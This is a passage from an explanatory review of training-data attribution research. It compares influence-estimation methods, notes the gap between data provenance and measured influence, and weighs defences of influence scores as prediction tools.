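Many of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the question. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun but links "boy" with "his". For facts in Wikipedia, though, 66% of the top ten contained only one of the two entities, and 19% contained both. Fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the top ten. The researchers attributed these fragments to a common adjustment that scales every gradient to the same length, which gives one name in a very short text a lot of weight.

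Those sentences may not be mistakes, since a model may well learn that "Buenos Aires" is a likely answer from thousands of mentions that don't name the country. Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without the high-scoring sentences outside the removed group, so the study can't show whether those sentences mattered. They cite a related experiment by Dai and colleagues, in which removing such indirect evidence for 15 grammatical phenomena reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences did.

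The three influence methods differ in how they approximate the Hessian. K-FAC, the most careful approximation, was best for grammar. TrackStar was slightly better for facts, and the method that ignores the Hessian was worst. The study used small models and one training run for each setting, and it scored samples of about five million sentences rather than the full data.

### Known origins and measured effects

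A record of where training data came from does not establish how the data affected the model either. *From Behavior to Provenance* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that makes predictions from tables and was trained entirely on 5,000 synthetic tasks. The program that generated the tasks recorded each task's ingredients, such as whether it contained a misleading shortcut. The researchers call this record provenance but stress that it is "not itself causal ground truth", because two tasks with the same ingredients can affect training differently.

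They removed the 5% of tasks with the highest influence scores and retrained. Performance on real tables fell by 0.013, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.002 when they removed tasks at random. Removing the lowest-scoring tasks improved performance by 0.003. These effects are small but in the expected direction.

For behaviour related to shortcuts, the two standards ranked the methods differently. Tasks with shortcuts were 1.81 times as common among TracIn's top 5% as in the whole set, compared with 1.60 times for the influence function. But when all the tasks had shortcuts, removing the influence function's top choices did more damage, exceeding random removal by 0.030, compared with 0.023 for TracIn. This difference is small, given that a handful of random removals varied by about 0.004 on the main measure. Even without it, finding tasks of the right kind is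 different from finding the tasks that affected the behaviour.

In fine-tuning, even removing influential examples can fail to have the predicted effect. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, scored training examples by their influence on whether a language model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They then deleted the most influential 2.5% or doubled their weight. Across four models, the effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted. Rewriting the responses in the same examples to teach the model to decline or to answer worked much better than rewriting random ones. The scores therefore identified useful examples to rewrite, but did not reliably predict the effect of removing or reweighting them, which is what influence scores are defined to estimate.

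### Methods built for prediction

In fairness, few of the researchers who develop these methods promised provenance. Ilyas and Engstrom define their goal as a fast function that predicts how a model would behave if its training data were different. By that standard, zero is the right score for the number 4 in the example of the mean, because removing it leaves the mean unchanged. The lineage, which contains all five numbers, doesn't help predict the effect of deleting one.

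Bae and colleagues make a similar defence of the older estimates. Someone looking for mislabelled examples needs to know only which examples to check, not what retraining from scratch would produce. Checking a wrong suggestion takes a few minutes. Removing the suggested documents and retraining, as Yu and colleagues did, can then test whether those documents mattered together.

The defence works for those uses because something else checks the result, but it doesn't justify treating the score itself as a finding about origin. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that this could lead to unfair payments, misplaced blame or the removal of the wrong data. If five people each supplied one of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, a scheme based on influence would pay nothing to whoever supplied the 4, even though the calculation used that number as much as any other.
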